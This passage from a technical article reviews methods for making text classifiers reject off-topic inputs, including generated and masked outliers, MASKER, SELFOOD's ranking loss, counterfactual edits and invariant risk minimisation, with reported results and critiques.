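In the paper's example, the seed "This article" comes from a Unix post. Science words such as "astronomy", "biology" and "climate" steer GPT-2 to continue it with a sentence about a study of climate change.

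The filter in the third step finds the centre of the training posts and the distance $d$ that 95% of them fall within. It then keeps the generated texts that lie between $d$ and $d + 10$ from the centre. Rawat and colleagues tried several margins and chose 10 because it gave the best detection. They do not say which outliers they used to choose it, and if they used the test outliers, the results make the method look somewhat better than it is.

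The table shows results for the LSTM classifier trained on the sports domain. The middle row uses real posts from the science and religion groups as auxiliary outliers.

| Training | Computing: AUROC | Computing: FPR@90 | Politics: AUROC | Politics: FPR@90 | Accuracy on sports posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 71% | 0.61 | 76% | 73% |
| Real outliers | 0.82 | 32% | 0.82 | 30% | 73% |
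| Generated outliers | 0.89 | 22% | 0.87 | 24% | 74% |

Accuracy on sports posts did not fall. But the classifier still wrongly rejects 22% of them when it is set to catch 90% of computing posts, which is a high error rate. RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the same pair of domains without any of these remedies. Operators with an old, weak classifier may therefore gain more from replacing it than from changing how it is trained.

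Rawat and colleagues say that the lists of steering words come from the "out-domain dataset", but they print only the list for science. They use the same notation for that dataset and for the test outliers, so it is unclear whether a list of computing words also steered the generator. If it did, the classifier would have seen imitation computing posts during training, and its lead over the classifier with real outliers would be partly due to leakage.

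Even the real auxiliary posts contain some computing vocabulary, because the science domain includes groups on electronics and cryptography. But that probably isn't the main reason for the improvement, since detection of political posts improved about as much.

The post about truck springs shows that the remedy can also make a particular error worse. Its score rose from 0.65 to 0.84 with real outliers and to 0.98 with generated ones. If the misleading words were indeed "apple" and "com", one explanation is that few auxiliary texts contained them, so training had little reason to reduce their weight. Another post, about truck headlights, went the other way, from 0.59 to 0.26 and then 0.19. (The last figure can't be an ordinary MSP, which is at least 0.20 for a classifier with five classes, so the paper's scores need some caution.)

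### Making outliers out of the sports posts

*Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither an auxiliary collection nor a text generator. It turns training texts into outliers by masking their most important words. The method ranks the words by the attention they receive in a fine-tuned model, then masks them one by one until the text's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class exceeds that of every training text. In the paper's example, a favourable film review loses "fantastic" and "impressive".

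The researchers then retrain the model on the original and masked texts, replacing some of the masks with random words. They add a loss that pulls together the embeddings of texts from the same class and pushes different classes apart. They treat the masked texts as an additional class in this loss, but the softmax still covers only the original classes.

Training on masked posts as outliers may not help with a shared word. A masked baseball post is a sports text without its main sports words, while the power-surge post has sports words but is not about sport. The model could learn from masked posts that "hit" and "run" distinguish a sports post from an outlier, which would make the error worse. But masking stops early, so some masked posts will keep a few sports words, and the model may learn from these that such words aren't enough to identify a sports post.

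Kim and colleagues report modest gains on CLINC150, the collection of requests to a virtual assistant. At a threshold that keeps 95% of supported requests, the share of unsupported ones that RoBERTa accepted fell from 20.1% to 15.6% with MSP, but only from 12.7% to 12.3% with the Mahalanobis distance. With that distance, training with a similar loss but no masked texts gave a slightly lower share, 11.2%. With half as much training data, the masked texts did help, lowering the share from 13.9% to 12.1%.

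MASKER, the method of Moon and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of the power-surge post because it also does the reverse and removes the context. It selects ten keywords per class on average, again by attention, and adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruct}} + \lambda_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat{x})\big)$$

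For the first penalty, the program hides each keyword with a probability of one half, and the model has to predict the hidden keywords from the remaining words. For example, it must use the context to recover "hit" in "He hit a drive to deep left". For the second penalty, the program removes 90% of the non-keywords on average, which leaves a text $\hat{x}$ consisting of little more than keywords. This penalty is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on $\hat{x}$. Outlier exposure has the same target, but here the outlier is a text such as "hit drive left", made from a genuine baseball post.

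In a bag-of-words classifier, the second penalty would lower the keywords' weights in all posts, including genuine ones. A contextual model can reduce the penalty by being confident only when the surrounding words also fit the topic.

Moon and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, using a quarter of the 50 product categories for training and the rest as outliers. The test is useful because both sets come from the same source and the outliers share many keywords with the known categories. BERT's AUROC rose from 0.785 to 0.855, while its accuracy on known categories changed only from 84.8% to 85.2%. About 0.02 of the AUROC gain came from switching to a classifier that gives each category a separate yes-or-no output, so that all the outputs can be low at once. When random words replaced the selected keywords, the first penalty brought no improvement and the second only a small one.

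The gains varied greatly when BERT was trained on 20 Newsgroups and tested with outliers from other collections. The AUROC rose from 0.870 to 0.986 on short film reviews but only from 0.854 to 0.870 on Amazon reviews, which cover some of the same subjects as the newsgroups, such as cars. None of these tests used sports for training and computing as the held-out topic, although the Amazon experiment is similar in design.

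### Ranking posts within each class

Ordinary training keeps raising the probability of the correct class, even for posts that the classifier already labels correctly, which encourages large weights. Mekala, Samavedhi and colleagues (2023), in *SELFOOD*, replace this goal with a ranking. For each class, every text that belongs to it should get a higher probability for that class than any text that doesn't. If $x_1$ is a baseball post and $x_2$ a hockey post, the loss for baseball is

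$$\text{SiLU}\big(p(\text{baseball} \mid x_2) - p(\text{baseball} \mid x_1)\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(t) = t\,\sigma(t)$$

Training acts only on the probability for $x_2$, which it lowers. Mekala and colleagues say that the loss reaches zero once the ranking is right, so it doesn't push the classifier to become more confident. This is only roughly true of the function they use, SiLU. Its slope is 0.93 when the ranking is completely wrong, 0.50 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.07 when the ranking is completely right. Training therefore lowers the probability for $x_2$ less strongly as the ranking improves, but it never stops lowering it.

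This limits the size of a shared word's weight but doesn't change which topic the weight favors. Training that lowers the probability of baseball for hockey posts and of hockey for baseball posts still leads the classifier to treat "hit" as evidence of baseball. The training data contain no non-sports text with "hit", so the classifier can't learn to ignore the word there. The power-surge post may score lower than before, but a real baseball post with the same words may also score lower.

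Across 24 comparisons with BERT and RoBERTa, the ranking loss gave a higher AUROC than ordinary training in 19, but in the others it was sometimes much lower. For RoBERTa trained on questions about climate, with news articles as outliers, the AUROC fell from 0.896 to 0.686. All the outliers came from a different dataset, so these results are little evidence of how the method would handle new subjects within one source. Mekala and colleagues also warn that the resulting model may be a poor classifier. Using it only to decide whether to accept a post, and an ordinary classifier to choose the sport, would avoid a loss of accuracy but take roughly twice the computation.

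### Counterfactual texts

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of training texts that keep the suspected word but change the correct label. For example, suppose 80 baseball posts and 20 hockey posts contain "hit". If an editor rewrites a copy of each post to be about the other sport while keeping "hit", the word occurs in 100 posts about each sport and its weight falls to zero. This prevents the error, but "hit" no longer helps the classifier tell the two sports apart.

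For rejecting outliers, it makes more sense to edit a sports post into an off-topic one, such as "A virus hit my hard drive", and train the classifier to give both sports equal probabilities on the edited text. This is outlier exposure with auxiliary texts that are certain to contain the word. In the simplified calculation above, 100 of them lower the weight to 0.62. A contextual model could also learn from each pair of original and edited posts which words around "hit" distinguish sports from other topics. The edits have to be written and checked, although language models can now do much of this work.

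Experiments with published counterfactual texts don't necessarily test this. Kim and colleagues use film reviews that Kaushik and co-workers edited in 2020 to reverse their sentiment, but only as outliers in a test, not for training. An edited review is also still favourable or unfavourable, so its correct label is one of the classifier's existing labels.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Some misleading words are accidents of one part of the data, like "software" in a single long discussion about baseball statistics. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to remove them by comparing several environments, such as posts from two different seasons. It looks for evidence that has the same meaning in each. The usual version minimises

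$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\Phi$ produces the logits and $R^e$ is the ordinary loss in environment $e$. The penalty measures whether multiplying all the logits by a slightly different constant would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the evidence is too strong or too weak there.

With one word of weight $\theta$, and a share $q_e$ of baseball posts among those that contain it, the penalty is

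$$\theta^2\,\big(\sigma(\theta) - q_e\big)^2$$

Suppose that 90% of the posts with "software" are about baseball in one season and 70% in the other. No single weight fits both figures, so the penalty is zero in both seasons only if $\theta = 0$, and a large enough $\lambda$ pushes the weight towards zero. If 80% of the posts with "hit" are about baseball in both seasons, a weight of 1.39 fits both, and IRM keeps that weight. IRM can thus remove an accidental cue like "software", but "hit" remains just as misleading in a post about a power surge.

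Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test on text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They created shortcuts in three datasets, including AG News, and varied the shortcuts' strength between two training environments. In one set-up, they inserted a token that matched the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other. They tested the classifier on texts in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong class. The table gives the accuracy on AG News.

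| Origin of the shortcut | Ordinary training, shortcut intact | IRM, shortcut intact | Ordinary training, shortcut reversed | IRM, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label determines the token | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| A hidden factor affects label and token | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Biased selection of articles | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |

Across all three datasets, IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points when the shortcut was reversed and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points when it was intact. The losses are the relevant figures for genuine sports texts that resemble the training data.

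The trade-off looks less favourable when the shortcut is a meaningful word. In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the names of two actors into film reviews, one mostly in favourable reviews and the other mostly in unfavourable ones. A misleading name lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy by 18.6 points. A moderate penalty reduced this drop to 14.6 points and raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A strong penalty reduced the drop to 4.9 points but lowered overall accuracy to 70.4%.

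Grunenwald and colleagues call the reversed texts out-of-distribution, but every test article still belongs to one of the four AG News classes and so has a correct label. Here the term means a text that fits none of the classifier's classes, such as a computing post sent to a sports classifier. A classifier could ignore the inserted tokens completely and still be 98% confident that a post about a disk drive is about baseball.

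IRM also needs environments in which the strength of the shortcut differs. If "software" is equally skewed in both seasons, IRM can't detect that it is a shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues attribute the mixed results of earlier work on text partly to this requirement, since IRM did better when researchers built environments around a known bias than when they used natural divisions such as genre.

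A flexible network may also avoid the penalty while keeping its shortcuts. Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that such a network can learn separate representations for different environments, so it could represent "software" differently in each season and keep both shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which probably makes this harder, so their results may not apply to a fully fine-tuned classifier.

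Ming and colleagues tested rejection more directly in experiments on images. IRM was one of the methods that did not reject spurious outliers significantly better than ordinary training did.
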